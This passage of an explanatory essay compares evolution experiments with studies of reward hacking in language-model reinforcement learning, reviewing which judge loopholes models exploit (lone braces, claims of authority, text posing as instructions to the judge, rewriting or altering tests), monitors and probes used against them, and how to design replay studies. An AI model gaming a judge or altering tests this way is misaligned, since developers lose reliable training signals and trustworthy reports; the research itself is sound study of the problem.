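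The comparison requires samples from before the trait appeared, because a new trait changes which later mutations are useful. It also requires samples from the same dates in populations that did not evolve the trait. Burmeister and colleagues took their six viruses from before the trait appeared, but only from populations that later evolved it. They could therefore explain how selection could favour the intermediate viruses, but not determine whether such viruses were rarer in the other 72 populations.

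Replays can supply more successes when the original experiment had few, but those successes show only what happens after the replay's starting point. The 15 extra switchers in *Pseudomonas* provided a great deal of information about the last mutation in lines 1 and 6, but none about why the other ten lines had not evolved switching.

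## Which loopholes language models exploit across reinforcement learning runs

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model as its only judge. The microbiologists had counted which populations evolved a trait and then looked for the reason, but Lyu, Zhao and Qin predicted before training which of the judge's flaws the model would exploit first.

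A judge of this kind compares an answer with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. It can recognise correct answers that a simple rule would miss, but some judges also accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a single opening brace. Researchers can find these flaws by testing a judge on bad answers, but they can't learn from this which bad answers a model will start to produce during training.

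The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is small by current standards, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Each run lasted 300 steps. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 32 problems, and the judge's verdicts on these 256 responses were the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but its results were not used in training.

### Why hard problems favour exploits

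Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose that the judge accepts one of eight attempts, which earns a reward of 1, and rejects the other seven, which earn 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the accepted attempt scores

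(1 − 0.125)/0.35 ≈ 2.5,

and each rejected attempt scores about −0.35. This score, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes an attempt more or less probable. If the judge accepts six of the eight attempts, each accepted one has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In general, when the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight attempts, each accepted one has an advantage of

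√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

An accepted exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on hard problems, where few attempts succeed without one. The team tested this on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to the hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to the easy ones, so an accepted answer's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

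### Fourteen patterns at three doses

The team studied 14 types of bad answers that earlier research had found could fool judges. They included stray symbols, random characters, bare claims that the answer was correct, text made to look like instructions to the judge, and opening phrases with no reasoning after them.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled responses fitted any of these patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the model would have earned a reward this way about once in 36 steps.

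Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with bad answers that showed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team divided the patterns into three groups and rotated the percentages among them to produce three starting models, so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage across the three models. About a quarter of each model's examples were bad answers. The team also fine-tuned a control model on the original 2,000 correct answers.

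The starting models already produced these patterns occasionally, so the exploits are not new in the way that citrate use was. The experiment can show which existing behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies, but not how a new one arises.

To decide when a run had developed an exploit, the team tested the model every 10 steps on 100 problems, twice each. They measured the share of the 200 answers that followed a given pattern, were wrong, and still got past the judge. They recorded an exploitation event when this share was at least five percentage points higher than at the start of the run in two consecutive tests, and they dated its onset to the earlier test.

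### Twelve runs out of 21

The model developed an exploit in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. It developed none in the 12 runs on easy problems or in the three control runs, which used hard problems.

| Judge | Runs on hard problems with an exploit |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 of 3 |
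| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0 of 3 |
| Three other judges combined | 5 of 9 |

The total of 12 out of 21 isn't directly comparable to the 24 out of 96 in the phage experiment, where all the flasks started alike. These runs were not replicates, because they used different judges and the three runs with each judge started from models with different doses. Those differences, rather than chance, may explain why only some runs developed an exploit.

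More accurate judges were sometimes easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier, which was built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, scored 97.9% on ordinary answers from the model being trained, compared with 93.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. Yet the model exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in only one. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a single brace as the answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

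None of the three control runs developed an exploit, which would be weak evidence on its own. All three runs with planted patterns and the same judge did develop one, but a split this complete would still arise by chance one time in ten. Events were also more common at higher doses. Across the 24 runs with the four judges named in the table, each dose had 112 chances to produce an event, one for every pattern that received it in each run. There were no events at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. This trend falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.056).

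The difference between hard and easy problems is clearer. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model developed an exploit only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened (*p* = 0.016). However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

### Exposure

A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it produces the right kind of bad answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the frequencies of these two events to get a pattern's exposure. With 256 responses per step,

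exposure = 256 × (share of responses that follow the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts).

This is the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start of training. The team estimated the first share by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting model on each set of problems, and the second share by testing each judge on 471 problems.

One starting model claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. Their exposure was

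256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3.

The same model offered an empty explanation, which asserted that the answer was correct without working it out, in 0.59% of responses. The judge accepted these 90% of the time, for an exposure of

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4.

The model exploited claims of authority. Empty explanations fooled the judge more easily, but claims of authority would earn more than twice as many rewards at first.

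In all 12 main runs with an exploit, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to produce an event. The pattern that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of these runs, and the pattern that the model produced most often came first in only two. In five runs, the pattern that came first was neither the most readily accepted nor the most often produced.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the judge's acceptance rate in predicting whether a model will exploit a given pattern at all. For a randomly chosen pair of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four named judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher about 97% of the time, compared with about 94% for acceptance rate alone. Most patterns had so little chance of success that either measure could rule them out, and exposure mattered more for choosing among the plausible candidates.

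Exposure also predicted when an exploit would appear. The team fitted a curve to the 12 first events, which works out as

step of onset ≈ 281/exposure^1.03.

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset, which comes around step 138 at an exposure of 2 and around step 67 at an exposure of 4. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an exploit takes hold after earning a roughly fixed number of rewards, although the number ranged from 234 to 804.

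### Ten predictions made in advance

The team fitted the timing curve after seeing the results of the main runs, so they recorded predictions for ten further runs before training them. Four of these repeated an earlier run with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might patch a known loophole. The team chose cases in which exposure and the judge's acceptance rate predicted different winners after the patch. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in three of the four runs, and the acceptance rate in none.

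Two of those three successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each the rule blocked a pattern that had lost in the original run, and the original winner won again. In the third, the rule blocked the original winner, and the pattern with the next-highest exposure won instead.

The failed prediction shows that exposure leaves out how a pattern's acceptance rate compares with the average. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the starting model's responses as a whole, so the pattern's rewards were barely above the group average and it did not spread. The same comparison helps explain why some patterns on the easy problems did not take hold despite exposures as high as 9.4. A bad answer that the judge accepts 60% of the time gives the model no advantage if the judge accepts 65% of all responses.

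Patching also delayed exploitation only briefly. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, the first exploit appeared 10 and 20 steps later than before.

The other six runs started from new models, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, one pattern was more common in the model's responses, while the judge accepted the other more readily. Exposure favoured the more common pattern in pair A (the example worked out above) and pair B, and the more readily accepted one in pair C.

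| Run | Exposure of winner | Exposure of other pattern | Predicted onset (90% window) | Actual onset | Later event for other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, seed 0 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 | none |
| Pair A, seed 1 | 3.37 | 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 | step 70 |
| Pair B, seed 0 | 4.33 | 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 | step 50 |
| Pair B, seed 1 | 4.55 | 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 | step 170 |
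| Pair C, seed 0 | 3.23 | 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 | none |
| Pair C, seed 1 | 3.66 | 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted the winner all six times, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. All six onsets fell within the predicted windows, but the windows were wide and every exploit appeared earlier than the central prediction.

These were also fairly easy tests of exposure as a predictor, because the team trained only starting models that showed a clear gap between the patterns, and each winning pattern had more than twice the exposure of the other. They abandoned another pairing before training because the measurements could not reliably separate the two patterns. The six runs are good evidence that exposure predicts the winner better than either of its parts, but they do not show how well it would predict the winner between patterns with similar exposure.

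### When another exploit takes over

In three of the six two-pattern runs, the losing pattern later had its own event and replaced the winner by step 300. The losing pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46 in these runs, lower than for any pattern that produced an event in the main runs. Later events also occurred in two main runs and one patched run. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later pattern more readily than the winner.

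This happens because GRPO compares each attempt with the average. At first most attempts fail, so any pattern that the judge often accepts does better than average, and the one that collects rewards fastest spreads. Once that pattern makes up most attempts, the average rises to its acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain an advantage. Clonal interference has a similar effect in microbes, where a lineage that spreads early can lose to a better one.

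The better pattern has to survive until then, which seems to depend partly on luck. The two runs of pair A had almost the same exposure for claims of authority. In one, empty explanations had an event of their own 20 steps after the first and replaced claims of authority by the end of the run. In the other, empty explanations disappeared from the model's responses and never recovered, even though their initial exposure was higher (1.35 against 0.89). Someone inspecting only the finished models would find different exploits and could miss that both runs began with the same one.

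### How far the result extends

All this evidence comes from one small model, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. The detectors covered only 14 known patterns, so they might miss exploits that a larger model would find. The team also had to make the patterns artificially more frequent, and the 33 main runs with planted patterns shared three starting models, so a peculiarity in one of those models could have affected 11 runs. If each starting model is counted once, including the six two-pattern models, exposure predicted every first winner for all nine models, while the model's own frequencies did so for four and the judge's acceptance rates for two. Exposure's advantage over acceptance rates is still significant (*p* = 0.016), but its advantage over frequencies is borderline (*p* = 0.063).

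No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 produced an event in the main runs, but exposures below that level are not safe in general. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its attempts, or about 0.23 attempts per step, roughly an eighth of Lyu's 1.92. It still learned the exploit in every run that had no countermeasures, usually within 80 to 100 steps. The learning rate was much higher than Lyu's, and the setups differed in other ways too.

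The timing rule may not carry over either. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company blog post, describes runs in which a model with about a billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest. The training secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word, which differed between runs.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
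|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The reward never rejected the word, so exposure depended only on how often the model used it. "Forgotten" was 25 times as common as "copper" but spread only four times as fast. Under Lyu's rule, "forgotten" would have taken less than two steps to spread. The results look more like steady exponential growth, in which the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency. Lyu's runs covered a narrower range of exposures, over which the two curves are harder to tell apart.

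The frequencies of the rare words are very uncertain, since the three lowest percentages match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. Prime Intellect concludes that no pattern is too rare to exploit, but the rarest word had reached only 47.7% of stories when its run ended at step 100, and the post mentions no repeat runs.

Difficulty also had a different effect in Prime Intellect's runs. In another series, the model had to write text that met explicit requirements, with a separate bonus for the hidden word. The word spread fastest when the requirements were almost impossible to meet (38 steps), more slowly when they were trivial (47 and 51), and slowest when the model could gradually improve (58 and 77). Lyu's model developed no exploits on easy problems because correct answers earned the same reward as bad answers that were accepted. Prime Intellect's bonus was added to the reward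 for the task, so including the word still increased the total reward when the task was easy. Without repeats, it is hard to know whether differences of a few steps are due to chance.

In September 2026, Shouli Wang and colleagues released CATCH, a testbed for coding exploits. Lyu and colleagues also cite it as evidence that a model's initial tendency and the difficulty of earning rewards affect when exploits emerge, but they do not say how many runs supported this.

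Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found in 325 coding runs that a model that used an exploit more often before training could take longer to adopt it widely than one that used it less. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing. This is consistent with Lyu's result, which compared patterns within the same run, where every pattern had the same settings.

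### Exploits that return from training data

Lyu's team planted bad answers, but examples of cheating can also enter training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could earn its reward by combining the given numbers to reach a target, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test.

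Two of eight models learned to cheat with reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, cheating rose to between 80% and 90% in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and near zero in Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuning resembles potentiation because it changed the odds of a later behaviour before that behaviour was common enough to notice. Unlike a typical potentiating mutation, it had directly taught the models a weak form of the behaviour.

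When Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the honest solutions, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, which is the best evidence that the cheating examples were responsible. They also fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Models generally began cheating sooner when the share was larger. Even at 5%, or 100 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time. The same model had cheated much less after training on the original data, which contained nearly twice as many cheating examples but far more honest ones. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number.

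Models with different training also cheated differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The fine-tuning may have taught the larger model its method, but the two models also differed in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

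*Countdown-Code* counts models and does not report how many times the team trained each one. Two of eight models is therefore more like two of eight species than two of eight replicate populations. We can't tell from this count whether Llama-3.1-8B would resist again in another run, or whether the two models that cheated without fine-tuning would always do so.

### How often repeated runs agree

Wong and colleagues ran each setup with three seeds and reported how many runs developed the exploit, counting a run if exploits outnumbered correct solutions at any training step. Besides the untreated runs, they tried several ways of catching exploits during training. Some used another language model as a monitor, while others used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. They then either discarded or penalised the flagged responses.

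Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two seeds for each of four models. They trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then ran reinforcement learning with prompts that didn't mention these methods.

| Model and treatment | Runs with the exploit | 95% interval |
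|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no countermeasure | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, discarding responses flagged by a language model | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, discarding responses flagged by a probe | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, penalising responses flagged by a probe | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| Two Olmo models, documents only | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Two GPT-OSS models, documents only | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

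The intervals for Qwen3-4B overlap too much to rank the countermeasures by these counts, but the counts do show that runs with the same treatment can end very differently. In most of the treated runs, the exploit either never developed or rose to between 40% and 60% of responses. In one setup, where a monitor with 90% accuracy penalised exploits, the average rate of 15% was not typical of any of the three runs, because one had developed the exploit and two had not.

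In Golechha's experiment, the outcomes differed by model family, not by seed. The intervals for those two rows are too narrow, because each row combines two models, and runs of the same model tend to resemble each other. The families also differed in their earlier training. The Olmo models had not yet learned to follow instructions when they were trained on the documents, while the GPT-OSS models had finished their original training. When Golechha and colleagues trained the models on the documents and also described the exploits in the prompts, all four models learned to cheat. So the GPT-OSS models could use the exploits but had not started to do so without hints in the prompts.

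Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used more runs per condition, but their purpose was to test whether a model that learns to cheat on coding problems also becomes more likely to do things like blackmail people or frame a colleague. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct five times with prompts that described the exploits, and four times after training it on artificial documents that presented cheating as acceptable.

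The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. The four runs that followed the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other five. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all come from those four runs one time in 126. Jose and Stastny rightly treated each run as one observation in this test, because even a thousand answers from one trained model are evidence about only one run.

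But they average the rate of cheating in their training curves only over runs that learned to cheat, and they describe nearly every run with the documents as cheating after 10 to 15 steps. These results are useful for studying what happens after a run finds an exploit, but not for estimating how likely a run is to find one.

The best evidence on timing across replicates comes from *SimHack*, in which Deng and colleagues trained the same model ten times under each of eight sets of conditions. They defined onset as the step at which half the responses were exploits. When they repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five, the median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by an average of 24%, and by 45% for one ordering of the problems. A single run can therefore be a poor guide to when an exploit will appear, even if every run eventually develops it. A simulation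 fitted to ten runs of a smaller model missed the larger model's median onset by 11% on average, so it was more accurate than a prediction from five real runs.

### Where the counts are missing

*SimHack* does not report how many of its runs never reached the 50% threshold. Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset for those runs, so their onset data do not distinguish exploits that appeared at the end from exploits that never appeared. Survival analysis would treat the runs that never reached the threshold as censored, like populations that had not evolved citrate use when an experiment stopped. At the lowest learning rate among the eight conditions, the median onset was identical in every split of the ten runs. This would happen if most or all of those runs never reached the threshold, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

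Other papers report averages. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over five training seeds. If the average rate of exploitation is 40%, all five runs may have reached 40%, or two may have reached 100% and three stayed at zero. A large standard deviation suggests such a split but does not reliably show how many runs fell on each side. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) trained game-playing and robot-control programs with ten seeds per configuration. They measured exploitation as a share of 15,247 episodes, the individual attempts within runs, so a high rate could come from many runs or from a few in which exploitation was constant.

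Reporting what happened in every run takes little space. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of much simpler learning programs, lists every seed in a table and labels what the program learned to do in each run.

Even complete counts depend on the definition of success, as they did for citrate use. An exploit would meet Lyu's threshold of a five-point rise long before it reached Deng's 50% threshold, so the same run could count as a success under one rule and a failure under the other. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore applies 12 pairs of thresholds to each run and reports the most common, earliest and latest onset dates.

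Researchers also tend to choose conditions in which exploits appear. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems and encouraged their models to try more varied answers because earlier settings had not produced exploits consistently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a rare account of such difficulties, reports that exploits were harder to produce through reinforcement learning than the group had expected, and that its Qwen models learned them very slowly unless asked to look for them. By contrast, Wong's team saw a Qwen model develop an exploit in every untreated run. Published counts are therefore a poor guide to how often exploits would appear in ordinary training, where nobody has adjusted the conditions to produce them.

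## Planning replicate and replay studies of exploits in training

Machine-learning researchers can replay training from checkpoints to find out when an exploit became likely, much as Blount's team replayed evolution from frozen samples. Researchers training a model can copy a checkpoint as often as they like.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

Unlike a frozen cell, which carries its whole genome, a file of model weights leaves out much of what determines how training will continue. Most training programs use an optimizer that sets each update partly from running averages of past updates. If researchers restore the weights without those averages, the first few updates will differ from those the original run would have made. Researchers also need to know which problems the run had already used. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that supervises training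 runs. When the agents resume a run from a checkpoint, they restore the model's parameters and the states of the optimizer, the trainer, the response generator and the data supply.

To start a replay, researchers restore all of this and change only the seed. The new seed can change the order of the remaining problems, the responses the model samples, or both. Keeping the order fixed isolates the effect of chance in sampling, while changing both shows more of the ways the run could have gone. It also helps to restart one branch with nothing changed, to check that saving and reloading has no effect of its own. The software behind *The Order Is The Message* (2026) allows a strict version of this check, because it also saves the state of the random-number generator and can reproduce a run bit for bit on the same hardware.

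Restarts after a crash are not replicates. In one of Tang's experiments, training failed 11 times in about two weeks, and the agents changed the learning rate and other settings as they restarted it, but all of this counts as one run. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) explicitly treats resumed segments as part of a single lineage, not as additional seeds.

### Branching experiments so far

Researchers have branched training runs for years, mostly for other purposes. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to a chosen step, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different order. They then blended the finished networks' weights in varying proportions. If the blends made hardly more errors than the two networks, the copies had settled into the same region of solutions. Copies made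 at the start of training failed this test in all but the smallest network. ResNet-20 copies passed if they separated after 3% of training, but copies of the larger ResNet-50 had to share the first 20%.

Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, which alone could have produced this result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two networks, training every copy for the full length after it separated, and the results hardly changed. A replay study of exploits needs the same control. The blending test is less useful for such a study because two language models could pass it and still differ in one rare behavior.

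More recent studies use similar designs. In *Flat oceans* (2026), pairs of small image classifiers inherit a parent's weights and optimizer state, then train on differently ordered data. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, first rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers. They then branched from several checkpoints and trained each branch for 40 more steps with rewards based on correctness. Training on confidence first gave the model no significant head start.

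Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, come closer to testing for potentiation. They trained six copies of a partly trained language model on another 500 million tokens (word fragments) each, using a different kind of text for each copy. After identical instruction training, the six scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. They then trained two of the copies, one previously trained on web pages and the other on safety-related text, with the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both learned the task equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety copy's by only 6.1.

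Ordinary tests had missed a difference that changed how the models responded to later training, much as a potentiating mutation can change the odds of a trait before the trait appears. The outcome, though, was the loss of an old behaviour rather than the appearance of a new one. The three seeds also repeated only the later training, not the 500 million tokens that were supposed to make the difference. A second model family showed the same pattern under another training method, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The effect nearly vanished when the team added the extra text to a model that had already trained on four trillion tokens.

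### Where training differs from evolution

In a flask of millions of cells, one lineage can grow while another dies out, but a training run has a single policy. Behaviours compete for probability within that policy, but they share the same weights, so rewarding one can strengthen or weaken others. The shared weights also make a checkpoint harder to purify than a frozen sample. Blount's team could pick Cit− cells from a sample that already contained some citrate users, but nobody can pick the non-exploiting part out of a policy.

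A model may already produce the exploit at a low rate before training starts. If researchers sample 4,000 responses from a checkpoint and find no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.075% by the rule of three. At that rate, the exploit would appear about 58 times in a training run of the size that Lyu and colleagues used, which generates 76,800 responses. Much of the wait for an exploit may therefore be the time a rare behaviour needs to spread, whereas in biology the wait for a novelty also includes the wait for the right mutation. This would explain why exposure predicted the timing of exploits so well.

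Random mutations arise whether or not they help the cell, and selection acts afterwards. A training algorithm instead computes each gradient update from the rewards, so the update itself favours whatever scored well. Chance enters mainly through the order of the problems and the responses that the model samples. Lenski's team could undo a single mutation in Avida, but each gradient update changes most of the weights slightly. The nearest equivalent would be to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat a stretch of training without a suspect group of problems or rewards.

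The last difference is in how independent the runs are. All 12 of Lenski's populations also came from one clone, but the machine-learning runs share a starting model that already has many learned behaviors. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes, citing Frankle's work, that copies trained further from the same pretrained weights tend to stay in the same region of solutions. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which prompts got past models' safety training. They found a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data.

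Runs that share a starting model can agree closely and give a false sense of certainty. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs from one fine-tuned model had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. The paper rightly describes this spread as the variability of the reinforcement learning stage alone. A new fine-tuning run might have changed all three rates.

### How many runs to plan for

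If each run has a chance *p* of developing an exploit, *n* independent runs will all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an exploit that develops in 5% of runs, three runs miss it 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, a team needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4,

or 59 runs. One success proves that the exploit can develop, but it leaves researchers with only one run to trace, as in the citrate case. Getting several successes takes about three times as many runs.

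| Share of runs that develop the exploit | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one | Runs for a 95% chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 | 16 |
| 20% | 51% | 14 | 44 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 | 181 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 | 913 |

These numbers apply to runs from one starting model, or to runs that each start from a different one. Suppose half of all pretrained models develop an exploit in 10% of runs and the other half never do, so the overall rate is 5%. If all 59 runs start from the same pretrained model, they will miss the exploit about half the time, because half the models can't produce it. If every run starts from a different model, they will miss it only about 5% of the time. Few teams could pretrain 59 models, but even four or five would reveal some of the variation between models.

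More seeds may also keep finding the same exploits. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for overly reliable ways of scoring in an ice hockey video game. Twenty ordinary runs with different seeds found only two: nine runs found one, and 11 found the other. A method that steered each new attempt away from earlier discoveries found both and eight more. Repeated runs can therefore estimate how often training will find a flaw, but they are a poor way to list the flaws that exist.

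### From three out of three to six out of eight

Comparing two training methods takes even more runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained an agent to solve equations step by step. In runs with the same settings, the agent either solved at least 27% of the test equations or stalled at 10% or less. O'Keeffe tried several methods for preventing the stall. The only one that succeeded in all three of its first runs gave the agent more practice on types of equation where it was improving or that it had rarely seen. O'Keeffe therefore expanded the test of that method to eight runs, and six succeeded, compared with three of five runs without it.

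Six successes in eight runs with the method, compared with three in five without it, are no evidence that the method helps (Fisher's exact *p* ≈ 1.0). The eight runs also appear to include the three successful runs that led to the method being chosen, which would leave three successes in the five added runs, the same as without the method. When several methods are tried, one can easily succeed in its first three runs by luck. If seven methods each had a 60% chance of success per run and got three runs each, at least one would succeed in all three about 82% of the time.

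O'Keeffe reports all of this, calls the comparison exploratory, and says a proper test would need at least 20 runs per method. Even 20 runs per method would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50% against 90%. If the true rates were 60% and 75%, a team would need about 150 runs per method for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The count also depends on whether crashed runs are included. Two of the eight runs stalled and then crashed, and O'Keeffe counted them as failures. Excluding them would change the result from six out of eight to six out of six, so it is safer to decide how to treat crashes before seeing any results.

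Splits like this also occur outside equation solving. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the top of a small language model 80 times and retrained each version on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the text, most versions scored near zero. At 10% they fell into two groups, one near zero and one that had at least learned to answer in the right format. Above 20%, all 80 versions did about as well as guessing or better. Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of tiny models on addition, and found that the share of successful runs rose gradually with model size while the most common score jumped.

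Someone who trained only one model per condition would have seen a sharp threshold, even though the odds were changing smoothly. The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. Resetting part of a model probably adds more randomness than changing the seed of a reinforcement learning run, so reinforcement learning runs that differ only in seed may split into two groups less often.

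### A replay study, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one run develops an exploit around step 240, and the team saved full checkpoints at steps 50, 100, 150 and 200. From each checkpoint, they start 20 branches with new seeds and train each for another 200 steps.

| Checkpoint | Branches that develop the exploit | Expected if the chance never changed | 95% interval for the chance |
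|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 0 of 20 | 2.5 | 0% to 17% |
| Step 100 | 1 of 20 | 2.5 | 0.1% to 25% |
| Step 150 | 1 of 20 | 2.5 | 0.1% to 25% |
| Step 200 | 8 of 20 | 2.5 | 19% to 64% |

If the exploit has the same small chance of taking hold at every step, branches from all four checkpoints should be equally likely to develop it. There were ten exploits in 80 branches, so each checkpoint should produce about 2.5. If something during the run potentiated the exploit, the count should be low for early checkpoints and higher from some checkpoint on.

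The constant-rarity prediction is this simple only because every branch gets the same amount of further training. If the team instead stopped every branch at step 400, branches from step 50 would have 350 steps to find the exploit, while branches from step 200 would have only 200. Constant rarity would then predict a lower count for later branches, which could hide a real rise. A learning rate that shrinks during training causes a similar problem because later branches would learn more slowly. The team can hold it constant or restart its schedule in every branch, as Frankle's team did in their control.

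The resampling test that Blount's team used on the citrate replays works here too. Number the checkpoints from 1 to 4 and average the numbers for the ten exploits:

(0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 8 × 4)/10 = 3.7.

If the checkpoint made no difference, the expected average would be 2.5. Ten branches drawn at random from the 80 would average 3.7 or more only about once in 10,000 tries, so constant rarity explains these results very poorly.

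It is harder to tell when the change happened. Exploits rose from one in 20 branches at step 150 to eight in 20 at step 200, a difference that is significant by itself (*p* = 0.02) and suggests that most of the rise came between those steps. But the first three checkpoints produced two exploits in 60 branches, which is compatible with any chance from 0.4% to 11.5%, so a smaller rise could have come earlier. The natural next step is to replay from checkpoints between 150 and 200, then repeat the replays on both sides of the largest jump with fresh seeds, because the largest of several noisy jumps is usually an overestimate.

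Twenty branches per checkpoint are about enough to detect a rise from 5% to 40% in the share of branches that develop an exploit. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 10%, would take about 140 per checkpoint. The team should sample the step-200 checkpoint heavily before interpreting the eight exploits found in its branches. If that policy already exploits the flaw in one response out of a hundred, the branches show how readily an existing exploit spreads rather than how readily a new one arises.

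### Replaying the runs that never developed the exploit

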